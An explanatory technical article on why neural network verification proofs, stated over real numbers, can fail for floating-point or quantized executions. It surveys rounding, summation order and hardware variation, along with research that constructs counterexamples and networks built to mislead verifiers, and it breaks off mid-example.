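# Real-number proofs and the floating-point or quantized execution of neural networks

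## Real-number networks and the arithmetic computers use

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through long chains of multiplications and additions, using constants set by a training procedure. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about such programs, for instance that no slight change to a photograph alters the label a network gives it. Most of these proofs are about a function on exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation or work in small integers, so the program that runs does not compute exactly the function in the proof. The difference is usually tiny, but researchers have found inputs on which a running network violates a property that a verification tool had proved.

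### What a network computes and what a verifier proves

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector z by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden layer with ReLU therefore computes max(0, Wz + b), entry by entry. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. In a classifier, it outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

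As an example, consider a network with one input x and two hidden nodes that compute max(0, 2x − 1) and max(0, x − 1). The output layer passes these values on as the scores of class A and class B. At x = 1 the scores are 1 and 0, so the network predicts A. The margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus that of a competing class, is 1.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a region. The property has the form "if the input satisfies one condition, then the output satisfies another". In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and proved that 42 of them never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. The most studied property is robustness. A network is robust at radius ε around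 an input if it assigns the same class to every input within distance ε, which holds whenever every margin stays positive throughout that region.

For the small network at x = 1 with ε = 0.4, x runs from 0.6 to 1.4. When x is below 1, the second node is off and the margin is 2x − 1. When x is above 1, both nodes are on and the margin is x. The smallest margin is 0.2, at x = 0.6, so the network is robust. A faster calculation bounds each score separately. Class A scores at least 0.2 and class B at most 0.4, so the margin is at least −0.2. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the network is robust, even though it is. The bound is loose because it combines A's lowest score, at x = 0.6, with B's highest, at x = 1.4, and no single input produces both.

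A verifier is complete if it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Going through the cases, as above, is complete, but bounding the scores separately can leave the question unsettled. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, describe a trade-off between completeness and scale, in which incomplete methods sometimes return "don't know" but can handle larger networks. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, so even one that always returns "don't know" is sound. Both calculations above are sound.

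Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the verifiers the literature calls sound are sound for the real-number model, which treats the network as a function on real numbers. This does not establish that they are sound for the deployed network, which a particular machine executes in a particular number format.

### Floating-point numbers

Machine-learning software usually uses 32-bit floating point, or float32, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes as the typical default in both PyTorch and TensorFlow. A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2, with a sign, a significand that holds the leading digits, and an exponent that determines how far to shift them. Float32 uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significand. The significand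 also has a 24th bit that isn't stored, because the leading digit of an ordinary binary number is always 1.

There are only finitely many such numbers, and the gaps between them widen as the numbers grow. Between 0.5 and 1 the gap is 2^-24. Between 2^24 and 2^25 it is 2, so float32 has no odd integers in that range. It also has no exact 0.6, the edge of the region in the example, and the closest available value is about 0.600000024.

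When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the machine by default rounds to the nearer one, or in a tie to the one whose last significand bit is 0. For an operation ∘ such as addition or multiplication, the computed result is then (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. The unit roundoff is the largest relative error of one rounded operation, and it depends only on the length of the significand.

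| Format | Significand bits | Unit roundoff u | Smallest normal number | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-16 | 2.2 × 10^-308 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float16 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-4 | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 65,504 |

Hardware accelerators may favour other short formats, such as the 8-bit FP8 and Google's bfloat16. Bfloat16 has nearly the same range as float32 but, according to *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020), only about three decimal digits of precision.

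The error formula fails at both ends of the range. Under rounding to nearest, a result too large for the format overflows to infinity. In float16 this happens not far above 65,000, which a sum of many products can reach. Near zero, below the smallest normal number, the format uses evenly spaced subnormal numbers, so the relative error can be much larger than u. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) covers this case by adding an absolute error to each multiplication. In float32 this error is at most 2^-150, half the smallest subnormal number. Some software replaces subnormal results with zero, which an error model has to allow for separately.

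A rounding error of one part in seventeen million is negligible in a single operation, but it can become significant after a subtraction. Szász and colleagues use the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 to contrast float32 with float64. The addition should give 16,777,217, which in float32 lies halfway between the neighbouring values 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the tie rule selects the lower one. Subtracting 2^24 then leaves 0. Float64 can represent 16,777,217, so it gives the correct answer, 1. The float32 calculation has only one rounding error, whose relative size is slightly below the bound u, but the subtraction removes the large part that the two numbers share and leaves an error as large as the correct answer.

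Networks do this kind of arithmetic constantly, because each score is a sum of many positive and negative products and the margin is a difference between two scores. Reordering the example as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 even in float32, so the order in which a machine adds the terms also matters to a proof.

### Integers in place of floating point

Phones and embedded devices often avoid floating point when running a network. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021), most of the energy goes into multiplying, adding and moving data, and the energy used by digital arithmetic typically grows between linearly and quadratically with the number of bits. A quantized network therefore stores its weights and activations as small integers with scale factors, and computes with those integers.

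In *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) describe the scheme they built for TensorFlow Lite. It represents a real number r by an 8-bit integer q, where r = S(q − Z). The scale S is a positive real number, and the zero-point Z is the integer that represents 0. All the values in an array of weights or activations share one S and one Z.

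In real arithmetic, a node with weights 0.734 and −0.412, bias 0.1, and inputs 1.5 and 0.9 has the value 0.734 × 1.5 − 0.412 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.8302. Suppose the weights are quantized with scale 0.01 and zero-point 128, and the inputs with scale 0.02 and zero-point 0.

1. Dividing 0.734 by 0.01 gives 73.4, which rounds to 73; adding the zero-point gives the stored integer 201. The weight −0.412 becomes −41, stored as 87. The inputs become 75 and 45 with no error.
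2. The machine subtracts the zero-points, multiplies, and adds the products in a 32-bit integer: 73 × 75 − 41 × 45 = 3,630. One unit of this sum is worth 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the bias of 0.1 enters as the integer 500, and the total is 4,130.
3. The next layer expects 8-bit inputs, here with scale 0.02 and zero-point 0. Converting the total means multiplying it by M = 0.0002/0.02 = 0.01, which gives 41.3. This rounds to 41.
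4. The machine clamps the result to the range 0 to 255. The value 41 is inside, so it stays, and it stands for 41 × 0.02 = 0.82.

The multiplier M is not an integer, so Jacob and colleagues write it as a power of two times a number between 0.5 and 1. Here M is 0.01, or 2^-6 × 0.64. The machine avoids any remaining floating-point operations by storing 0.64 as the integer nearest to 0.64 × 2^31, multiplying by that integer, and shifting the product's bits to the right with rounding.

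The deployed value differs from the real one by 0.0102. Rounding the weights contributed 0.0042, and rounding after the rescaling contributed 0.006. The error is more than one per cent, whereas a float32 operation errs by less than a ten-thousandth of one per cent. Clamping can cause much larger errors. A total of 30,000 represents 6.0, but it rescales to 300, clamps to 255, and comes out as 5.1. At the lower end the clamp is useful, because with a zero-point of 0 it performs the ReLU by replacing negative values with zero.

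Integers are easier to reason about in one respect. The additions in the 32-bit sum are exact, and their order makes no difference, as long as the sum does not overflow. A product of two 8-bit values is at most 255 × 255 = 65,025, so a sum of up to 33,025 such products always fits, ignoring the bias. All the error comes from storing the numbers, rescaling, rounding and clamping.

### The two places where rounding enters

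Rounding happens in the verifier as well as in the network's execution, because the verifier is also a numerical program. Murray treats the two as separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other.

The small network at radius 0.4 shows how rounding can affect the verifier. If a verifier computes the lower edge of the region, 1 − 0.4, in float32, it gets 0.600000024, which gives a smallest margin of 0.200000048. The true smallest margin is 0.2, so the reported lower bound is too high, which is the unsafe direction. The error is harmless here because 0.2 is far from zero. But if the true smallest margin were −0.00000001, an error of the same size would make the verifier report a false property as proved. The proof would be wrong even for the real-number model, apart from any rounding when the network runs.

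Verifiers use floating-point arithmetic despite this risk because it is faster. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, and can need millions of steps on a large network. Katz and colleagues estimated that exact arithmetic would take at least ten times as long as floating point, so they used float64 with a safeguard. After every 5,000 steps, the program measured the accumulated error and, if it exceeded 10^-6, rebuilt its working equations from the original ones. Most of their experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. They wrote that the safeguard raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard note that the mixed-integer solvers used in other complete verifiers also work in floating point.

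A verifier that calculated in exact fractions would remove this problem. Its proofs would be correct for the real-number model, but a float32 network could still violate them. Szász and colleagues report often meeting the belief that it could not, and they answer that full-precision verification helps only where the deployed network also runs in full precision.

### Why verifiers use real numbers

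There were good reasons to treat the network as a function on the reals, even if doing so may look careless given all this. The best reason is that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) encodes each ReLU as two conditional statements, one setting the output equal to the incoming value if that value is positive, and the other setting the output to 0 otherwise. Once someone fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network becomes a single linear function. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) explains that the input region, the on-off pattern and the violation of the property then all become linear inequalities, and linear programming decides in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them together.

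The remaining difficulty is the number of patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues found that their program could skip nearly all of them, because after it had split on roughly a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds it had derived often determined the states of the rest. Later tools can handle much larger networks. According to Manino and colleagues, the best can verify properties such as robustness for networks with more than a million neurons.

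Rounding breaks this structure because it turns a linear sum into a step function, and every operation in the network adds its own steps. It also undermines methods that rely on smoothness, such as verifiers that bound how fast the margin can change as the input moves. Murray observes that no such bound exists for a floating-point network, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. A general-purpose solver can instead work from a bit-by-bit description of the machine's arithmetic. Albarghouthi remarks that, surprisingly, this takes more computation in practice than solving the problem over the reals, even though the machine has only finitely many numbers.

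The other major advantage of a proof about the real-number model is that it does not depend on a particular chip, library or order of addition, so it needs no revision when any of these changes. A proof about the arithmetic a computer performs requires details that are often unavailable. The survey *floatingpoint arithmetic* notes that machine-learning cores frequently lack clear documentation of their arithmetic, so researchers design numerical tests to guess what the operators do. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that ONNX, the file format most verifiers use for input networks, has no formal definition of what its operations compute.

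The field's annual competition has no shared mathematical meaning by which to judge counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how the organisers instead checked each submitted counterexample by running it in one fixed version of one software package. They concede that the numerical details of the execution could still change the status of a counterexample very close to the boundary, and that using a fixed version makes the verdict reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

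The real-number model is also a good approximation much of the time. Murray found that the rounding errors of ordinarily trained float32 networks were very small, while most test images passed the robustness check by a comfortable margin. But a verifier that works only with real numbers does not account for those errors, so its proof is the same whether they are small or large.

Roy and colleagues want to keep real-number verification but make its assumption explicit. Their query language, which is used to give a verifier the property to prove, now has a number type called "real". A user who chooses this type allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network that actually runs.

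## Deciding which computation the proof is about

Anyone who wants a proof to hold for a network as it actually runs must first specify the computation. The proof can be about the real-number model, every execution in a class (for example, float32 with the additions in any order), or one fixed implementation on one kind of machine.

The real-number model is the easiest computation to verify, and a proof about it still holds if the chip or library changes. To extend the proof to an execution, one must bound the deviation (the difference between the deployed network's value and the real-number model's at the same input) and show that the margin exceeds this bound.

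A proof about a class of executions suits a network that will run on machines nobody has chosen yet, or on a GPU that adds in a different order from one run to the next. The proof still holds after a driver update if the new driver's executions stay within the class. But the bounds have to allow for the worst execution in the class, so a verifier may fail to prove robustness for a network that is robust on every machine it will run on. The class also has to include what the hardware really does, which can be hard to ensure.

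A proof about one fixed implementation allows the tightest bounds. This suits an embedded controller whose compiled code doesn't change, and software verifiers can work on such code directly. But the user has to know every numerical detail of the execution, and the proof no longer applies when any detail changes.

### The verification problem for a deployed network

Szász and colleagues state formally what a proof about an execution has to establish. They write the real-number model as f(x; θ), where θ is the list of parameters, and add a last layer that subtracts each competing score from the score of the predicted class, so that the outputs are margins. Robustness of the real-number model at radius ε around an input x* is then the statement:

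for every real x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, f(x; θ) ≥ 0.

The deployed network is r(x; θ, E), where E stands for the environment: the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. Its robustness is the statement:

for every representable x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, and every z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0.

Here x ranges only over inputs that the number format can represent. In the small network with radius 0.4, the real-number region starts at 0.6, but the smallest float32 input inside it is about 0.600000024. A violation that occurred only between those two numbers would not count.

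The value of r is a set because some environments are not deterministic. The set contains every output with nonzero probability, so a result that appears once in a billion runs matters as much as the usual one. In a deterministic environment, the set has one member. If E does not specify the summation order, the same formula describes a class of executions.

A property can hold for the real-number model and fail for the deployed network, or the reverse. At a given input, rounding can push a positive margin below zero, which violates the property, or turn a slightly negative margin into zero, which satisfies it.

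### Why bounds for one summation order can miss another

A verifier that uses interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound. With outward rounding, it rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the interval still contains the exact value. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval also contains the floating-point result if the machine adds in the same order and format as the verifier. Suppose the machine's two operands lie inside the verifier's two intervals. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the machine's rounded sum is at least the rounded-down sum of the lower bounds and at most the rounded-up sum of the upper bounds. The same argument applies to each later addition.

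The guarantee disappears when the machine uses another order, and three numbers are enough to show it. Between 2^53 and 2^54, float64 has only even integers. An example from Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, adds 2^53, 1 and 1 in two ways:

| Order | Float64 result | Outward-rounded interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| 2^53 + (1 + 1) | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

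In the top row, 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between two float64 numbers, and the tie rule rounds it to 2^53. Adding the other 1 gives 2^53 again for the same reason. The interval is wide because both additions round down for the lower end and up for the upper end. In the bottom row, 1 + 1 is exactly 2 and 2^53 + 2 is a float64 number, so outward rounding changes nothing and the interval is the single point 2^53 + 2. This interval correctly bounds the real-number model, whose sum is exactly 2^53 + 2, but it excludes 2^53, the result a machine gets by adding from left to right.

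If a verifier adds the numbers in decreasing order, its interval does not always cover those from other orders. Adding the largest number first works in this example, but Szász and colleagues prove that decreasing order does not always give the smallest possible result. Added in decreasing order, the numbers 2^53 − 1, 3, 2 and 2 give 2^53 + 6 without any rounding, so the interval is again a point. A machine that starts from 2^53 − 1 and adds both 2s before the 3 gets 2^53 + 4, which is outside that interval.

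Verifiers that carry linear expressions through the network, instead of plain intervals, have the same weakness, because their calculation reduces to interval arithmetic when the terms are constants. Some of them widen each interval by an extra term meant to cover floating-point error, but the widened interval can still miss the computed result. If a float64 sum starts with 2^53 and then adds nine 1s one at a time, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 2^53. If the verifier adds the 1s first, its widened interval still lies entirely above 2^53.

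### The test of existing verifiers

The lost 2 becomes serious when a later term cancels the 2^53, and Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks in which this happens. They added a component whose value depends on the precision or the summation order to a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. The modified network behaves like the original in some environments, classifying 98.11% of the test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0.11% in others because the component shifts the answers to different classes.

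They ran eight verifiers on these networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN BaB, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They used three set-ups of β-CROWN BaB, for a total of ten configurations. The complete verifiers had proved the original network robust at radius 0.1 for 97 of the first 100 test images. A configuration passed if it certified none of those images for the modified network.

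The researchers ran the order-dependent networks in eight environments on one computer to see where the networks change their behaviour. Each environment combined a software library (PyTorch or Flux), a CPU or GPU, and a batch size of one or ten images.

| Behaviour depends on | Environments with wrong behaviour | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | all runs in the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
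| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In three of the four combinations of library and hardware, the easy-to-detect network behaved correctly at one batch size and wrongly at the other, with nothing else changed.

These rows vary in how strong their evidence is. In the easy-to-detect network, the exact value of the added component already triggers the wrong behaviour, so any verifier sound for the real-number model should reject it, and all of them did. The real-number models of the two harder networks behave well, so their certificates are true of those models but false of some possible executions. The configurations that detected the middle network were DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two verifiers that extend them. The researchers attribute this to luck, since their own proofs rule out a general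 guarantee. None of the eight environments used any of the few summation orders that trigger the hardest network. Missing it counts against a verifier only if the claim is supposed to cover every order.

The precision test is the more damaging one, because float32 and float64 are both common and no configuration passed. One of the ten failures differed from the others because the certificate was false even for the real-number model. In that case, β-CROWN running in float32 certified a network that goes wrong in float64, where the added component has its exact value. Rounding inside the verifier caused the error.

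The added weights are very large, and Szász and colleagues concede that anyone inspecting the network would notice them. The experiment disproves the general claim that these verifiers are sound for deployed networks, but it was not designed to measure how often an ordinarily trained network violates its certificate.

### The cost of covering every order

A verifier using interval arithmetic could cover every summation order by computing its lower bound with the order that gives the smallest result and its upper bound with the order that gives the largest. Finding these orders by trial is impractical, because even sixteen terms in a fixed sequence can be bracketed in 9,694,845 ways, and reordering the terms adds more.

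Szász and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the search for the exact extremes is NP-hard, which would mean that no method can do it in polynomial time for every input unless P = NP. They cite a 2000 result by Kao and Wang that a very similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard when the terms have both signs. A short formula gives a looser bound that holds for every order, so the difficulty is in getting a tight guarantee for the whole class.

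Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers that are sound for deployed networks will have to assume a great deal about the environment. A deterministic environment helps most, because the verifier can then follow the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the machine.

Another option is to make the order of addition irrelevant. *CertiSum* (2026), which deals with training that produces identical bits on different platforms, explains that an accumulator can be wide enough to hold a sum without intermediate rounding. The machine then rounds once, at the end, so every order gives the same bits. However, *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes order-independent algorithms as highly inefficient and rarely used in industry.

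### How much platforms differ

The outputs of ordinary networks also vary with the environment, though the predicted class rarely changes. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations with the same version of TensorFlow and got up to 26 different output vectors from the same weights and input.

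Each of the 64 CPU configurations gave identical results on every run. Results differed between configurations because the number of cores and the width of the vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, affect how the machine groups the additions. On the GPUs, however, 39 of the 99 outputs varied between runs. TensorFlow had several algorithms for each convolution, timed each one once just before the first inference, and kept the fastest, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer could change the choice. On one GPU, 33 repetitions of the same inference used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

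Schlögl and colleagues found that changes of class were rare on natural inputs, but could provoke them by searching for synthetic inputs so close to the boundary between two classes that platforms label them differently. In an example from their slides, two Intel processors and an AMD processor all label the starting image "shirt" with a confidence of about 0.987. The Intel processors also label the input produced by the search "shirt", with a confidence of 0.50000011, but the AMD processor labels it "coat", with 0.49999996. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes the same pattern for medical images, where numerical differences are harmless when the margin is large and become visible when they change the leading class.

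More recent measurements agree with the 2023 study, which used a TensorFlow version that is now old. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added the squares of 10,000 matrix entries of 0.01, which should give 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994, one float32 step below 1, and an H100 returned 0.99999905, sixteen steps below. They conclude that a trained model corresponds to a family of close but distinct functions, depending on the hardware. The mathematical library also matters, and in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) report subtle differences between the libraries of Intel, Nvidia and Apple.

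Some of the variation between runs is avoidable. On GPUs, it can come from atomic operations, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating point non associativity on reproducibility*, studied deterministic replacements for these operations, PyTorch's deterministic settings, and an accelerator from Groq with deterministic hardware. Such settings don't necessarily make different kinds of machine produce the same results. According to Schlögl and colleagues, TensorFlow's deterministic option selects the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest, but this choice can differ between GPUs because they support different algorithms.

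*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares measured differences with theoretical bounds for four networks, including a language model with 8 billion parameters, on four types of GPU. In the transformer networks, the deviations of individual operations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case rounding bounds. A measured range is good enough for the paper's purpose, which is to check whether a cloud provider ran the right model, but it can't replace a bound in a proof because an untested input may exceed it. The ratio still shows how pessimistic a proof about a whole class of executions can be.

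### Finding out what a machine computes

Xie and colleagues' tool FPRev recovers an undocumented summation order by running the code on special inputs. Each input is all 1s except for two entries, a huge number M and −M. Any 1 that the machine adds to M or −M before the two cancel is lost to rounding, so the output is the number of 1s that join the sum afterward.

Suppose a machine adds four terms from left to right, with M in first place and −M in third. The 1 in second place is lost to rounding when it is added to M, but the 1 in fourth place survives, so the output is 1. This output shows that three of the four terms had been combined by the time M and −M cancelled. FPRev repeats the test with other pairs of positions to reconstruct the complete tree of additions, which takes about a second for 8,192 terms. The method assumes that the order is fixed for a given implementation and machine,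 so if a GPU picks a new algorithm in each session, FPRev can describe only one algorithm at a time.

Xie and colleagues found that NumPy's plain summation added terms in the same order on three CPUs, but its matrix-vector product did not. Two of the CPUs added the even-numbered and odd-numbered terms separately, while the third added all the terms in sequence. PyTorch likewise used the same order for plain sums on three generations of Nvidia GPU (the V100, A100 and H100), but different orders for matrix products.

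In half precision those products run on tensor cores, hardware units for matrix multiplication that add terms in groups rather than in pairs. A tensor core aligns the terms in a group to the largest one, drops the low-order bits that no longer fit, and adds the whole group at once. The group has 5 terms on the V100, 9 on the A100 and 17 on the H100. A proof about "every summation order" can therefore leave out tensor cores. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines an order as a sequence of steps that each replace two terms with their rounded sum. That definition covers a huge number of executions, but not the group addition on tensor cores.

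The number of bits kept after alignment also varies. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, found that for half-precision inputs the V100 keeps 23 bits after the binary point, the A100 24 and the H100 25. A V100 therefore cuts off both small terms in 1 + 2^-24 + 2^-24 and returns 1, while the other two return the exact sum, 1 + 2^-23. The result can also depend on which factors produce a given product. On a V100, 1.5 × 1.5 + 2^-23 + 2^-23 gives 2.25 + 2^-22, but 1 × 2.25 + 2^-23 + 2^-23 gives 2.25.

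Khattak and Mikaitis found that last effect because an earlier model of the chip gave different results from the chip. They refined their own models until these matched the hardware on sets of up to ten million random inputs. That is good evidence but not a proof, since a single 16-term dot product of 8-bit numbers has about 10^77 possible inputs. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the same software to AMD's chips. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the behaviour of three generations of Nvidia chips as logical formulas for an automated solver, which is closer to the form a verifier would need.

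### What to record

A proof about an execution depends on a record of the details that determine its rounding. If a detail is unknown, a proof is still possible, but it must cover executions with every value that detail could take.

| Detail | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Number format | The format of inputs, weights and intermediate values, and the rounding mode |
| Accumulation width | How many bits a running sum keeps, and whether the machine rounds or cuts off the rest |
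| Summation order | The tree of additions, or else the library version, convolution algorithm, core count and batch size that determine it |
| Fused operations | Where the machine multiplies and adds with a single rounding, and how many terms it adds at once |
| Subnormals | Whether the machine keeps them or replaces them with zero, for inputs and for results |
| Activation library | Which implementation computes functions such as the exponential |
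| Layer folding | Which layers the software merges before execution, and the weights that result |

Two programs can use different accumulation widths even on the same chip with the same input format. With 8-bit floating-point inputs, Khattak and Mikaitis found that the H100's dedicated unit keeps 13 bits after the binary point, while the newer B200's keeps 25. The H100 also has an instruction that converts the same inputs to float16 and sends them to the float16 unit, which keeps 25 bits.

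Fusing a multiplication with an addition removes one rounding, which generally changes the result and makes it more accurate. In float32, let a = 1 + 2^-12. The exact square is 1 + 2^-11 + 2^-24, which rounds to 1 + 2^-11. Subtracting 1 + 2^-11 then leaves 0. A fused operation subtracts from the unrounded square and returns 2^-24. A compiler may choose either version, so a reader may not be able to tell from the source code alone which one runs.

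A description of the computation doesn't need to name the library used for ReLU, because ReLU only selects one of two numbers and rounds nothing. It does need to name the library for functions such as the exponential. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that the floating-point standard recommends correct rounding for these functions, but mainstream compilers supply various approximations. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, also requires choosing whether to subtract the same constant from every score. Implementations do this to avoid overflow, and it changes the rounding but not the exact result.

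Layer folding alters the stored parameters. It is commonly applied to batch normalization, which rescales the output of the previous layer. Instead of computing s(Wz), the software can multiply the weights by s in advance and store the rounded product as new weights. The two networks would compute the same function in real arithmetic, but in floating point the folded network has different parameters, so a verifier that reads the unfolded file analyses a different program.

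The ONNX files that verifiers read omit much of this information. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX does not specify the order of operations. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence, as an operator that takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For other operators, it refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. PyTorch and Keras let users fix which algorithm runs, but the ONNX runtime does not.

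The ONNX file is also a conversion of the original network. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, this conversion is still largely manual and unverified, and the format has no translation back. They say verification papers usually assume that a guarantee about the ONNX version extends to the original implementation without showing that the two agree, a problem they call the implementation gap. A working group in the ONNX community has started on a stricter profile for safety-related systems, which they described in 2025 as still embryonic.

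## Searching for inputs that contradict a real-number proof

A robustness claim is false if the running network puts any input x′ within distance ε of x in a different class. Ordinary attacks look for such an input by repeatedly changing x to reduce the margin. But if a verifier has correctly proved the real-number model robust, the real margin is positive throughout the region, and only rounding can push the computed margin below zero. A search therefore has to find inputs where the real margin is smaller than the network's rounding error.

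### The edge of a complete verifier's proof

Jia and Rinard found such inputs by choosing x as well as x′. If x is slightly more than ε from the decision boundary, the region around it stops just short of the boundary. The smallest margin in the region is then barely positive, and a complete verifier has to report that the network is robust.

In the small example network, the margin is 2x − 1 for inputs below 1. With ε = 0.4, the smallest margin around x is 2(x − 0.4) − 1, which is zero at x = 0.9. At x = 0.90000001, the smallest margin is 0.00000002, so the network is robust there. A network this simple makes no rounding error at that point, but an error of that size is normal in a float32 network that sums hundreds of products.

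Jia and Rinard prove that a continuous network has inputs that are robust for a class by an arbitrarily small margin if it robustly classifies at least one input as that class and classifies at least one other input differently. As x moves from the first input to the second, the smallest margin around x changes continuously from positive to negative, so it passes through every small positive value.

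Rounding errors do not change smoothly with the input. In one experiment, changing a single pixel by at most 10^-6 made the scores jump irregularly, even though every ReLU stayed in the same state. Someone with an input close enough to the boundary can therefore try many tiny changes until the rounding error happens to shift the scores in the desired direction.

The target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the search for the smallest margin into a mixed-integer optimisation problem and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. The two networks each had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. One classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and the other classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and each pixel could change by at most ε, which was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The search had three steps:

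1. Take a test image that the verifier proves robust, and darken it by multiplying every pixel by a factor α. Use binary search to find an α for which the verifier still proves robustness, although it no longer does so for a factor smaller by less than 10^-7. The darkened image is x.
2. Ask the verifier whether the margin stays above a threshold throughout the region around x. Adjust the threshold until the highest one it can prove and the lowest one it can't are within 10^-7 of each other. For the latter, the verifier returns an input that falls short, and this input has almost the smallest margin in the region.
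3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10^-7 to small patches of that input, keeping every pixel within ε of x. Run the network after each change and keep the change if the margin falls. If the margin is negative after 1,000 rounds, the result is x′.

Only the last step involves running the network. Jia and Rinard carried out that step separately for five ways PyTorch can compute a convolution. With 32 images from each of two datasets, this made 320 cases, and they found a violation in 82.

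| Convolution method | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but makes larger rounding errors, which probably explains why it failed most often.

The search's failure in the other 238 cases is weak evidence that the verifier's proofs hold for the running network. Jia and Rinard attribute these failures to the verifier running out of time before the search got close enough to the boundary, or to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the second step produced an input whose margin in the running network was below 8.3 × 10^-7. In 18 of these, the margin was already negative before any random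 changes.

The experiment does not show how many of the violations came from the network's arithmetic alone. The contradicted proofs are all false for the running network, but some may also have been false for the real-number model, because Gurobi works in float64 and the search allowed for an error of about 3 × 10^-6 in the minimum it reported.

### An incomplete verifier and a network built to defeat it

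Incomplete verifiers are harder to contradict this way because their bounds are loose. Jia and Rinard tried CROWN, which bounds the scores by carrying linear expressions through the network. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images. MIPVerify had certified all of the darkened images, but CROWN certified none of them because its bounds were too loose for images so close to the boundary.

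They then considered an adversary who can also design the network, such as an untrusted supplier to a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network. Their network takes a 13 × 13 image and passes it through a convolutional layer and two fully connected layers to a single ReLU neuron, whose output is the score of the first class. The second class always scores 10^-7.

The biases are chosen so that every earlier ReLU is on throughout the region and the value entering the last neuron has a maximum of zero. In real arithmetic, the first class therefore always scores 0 and the second class wins by 10^-7.

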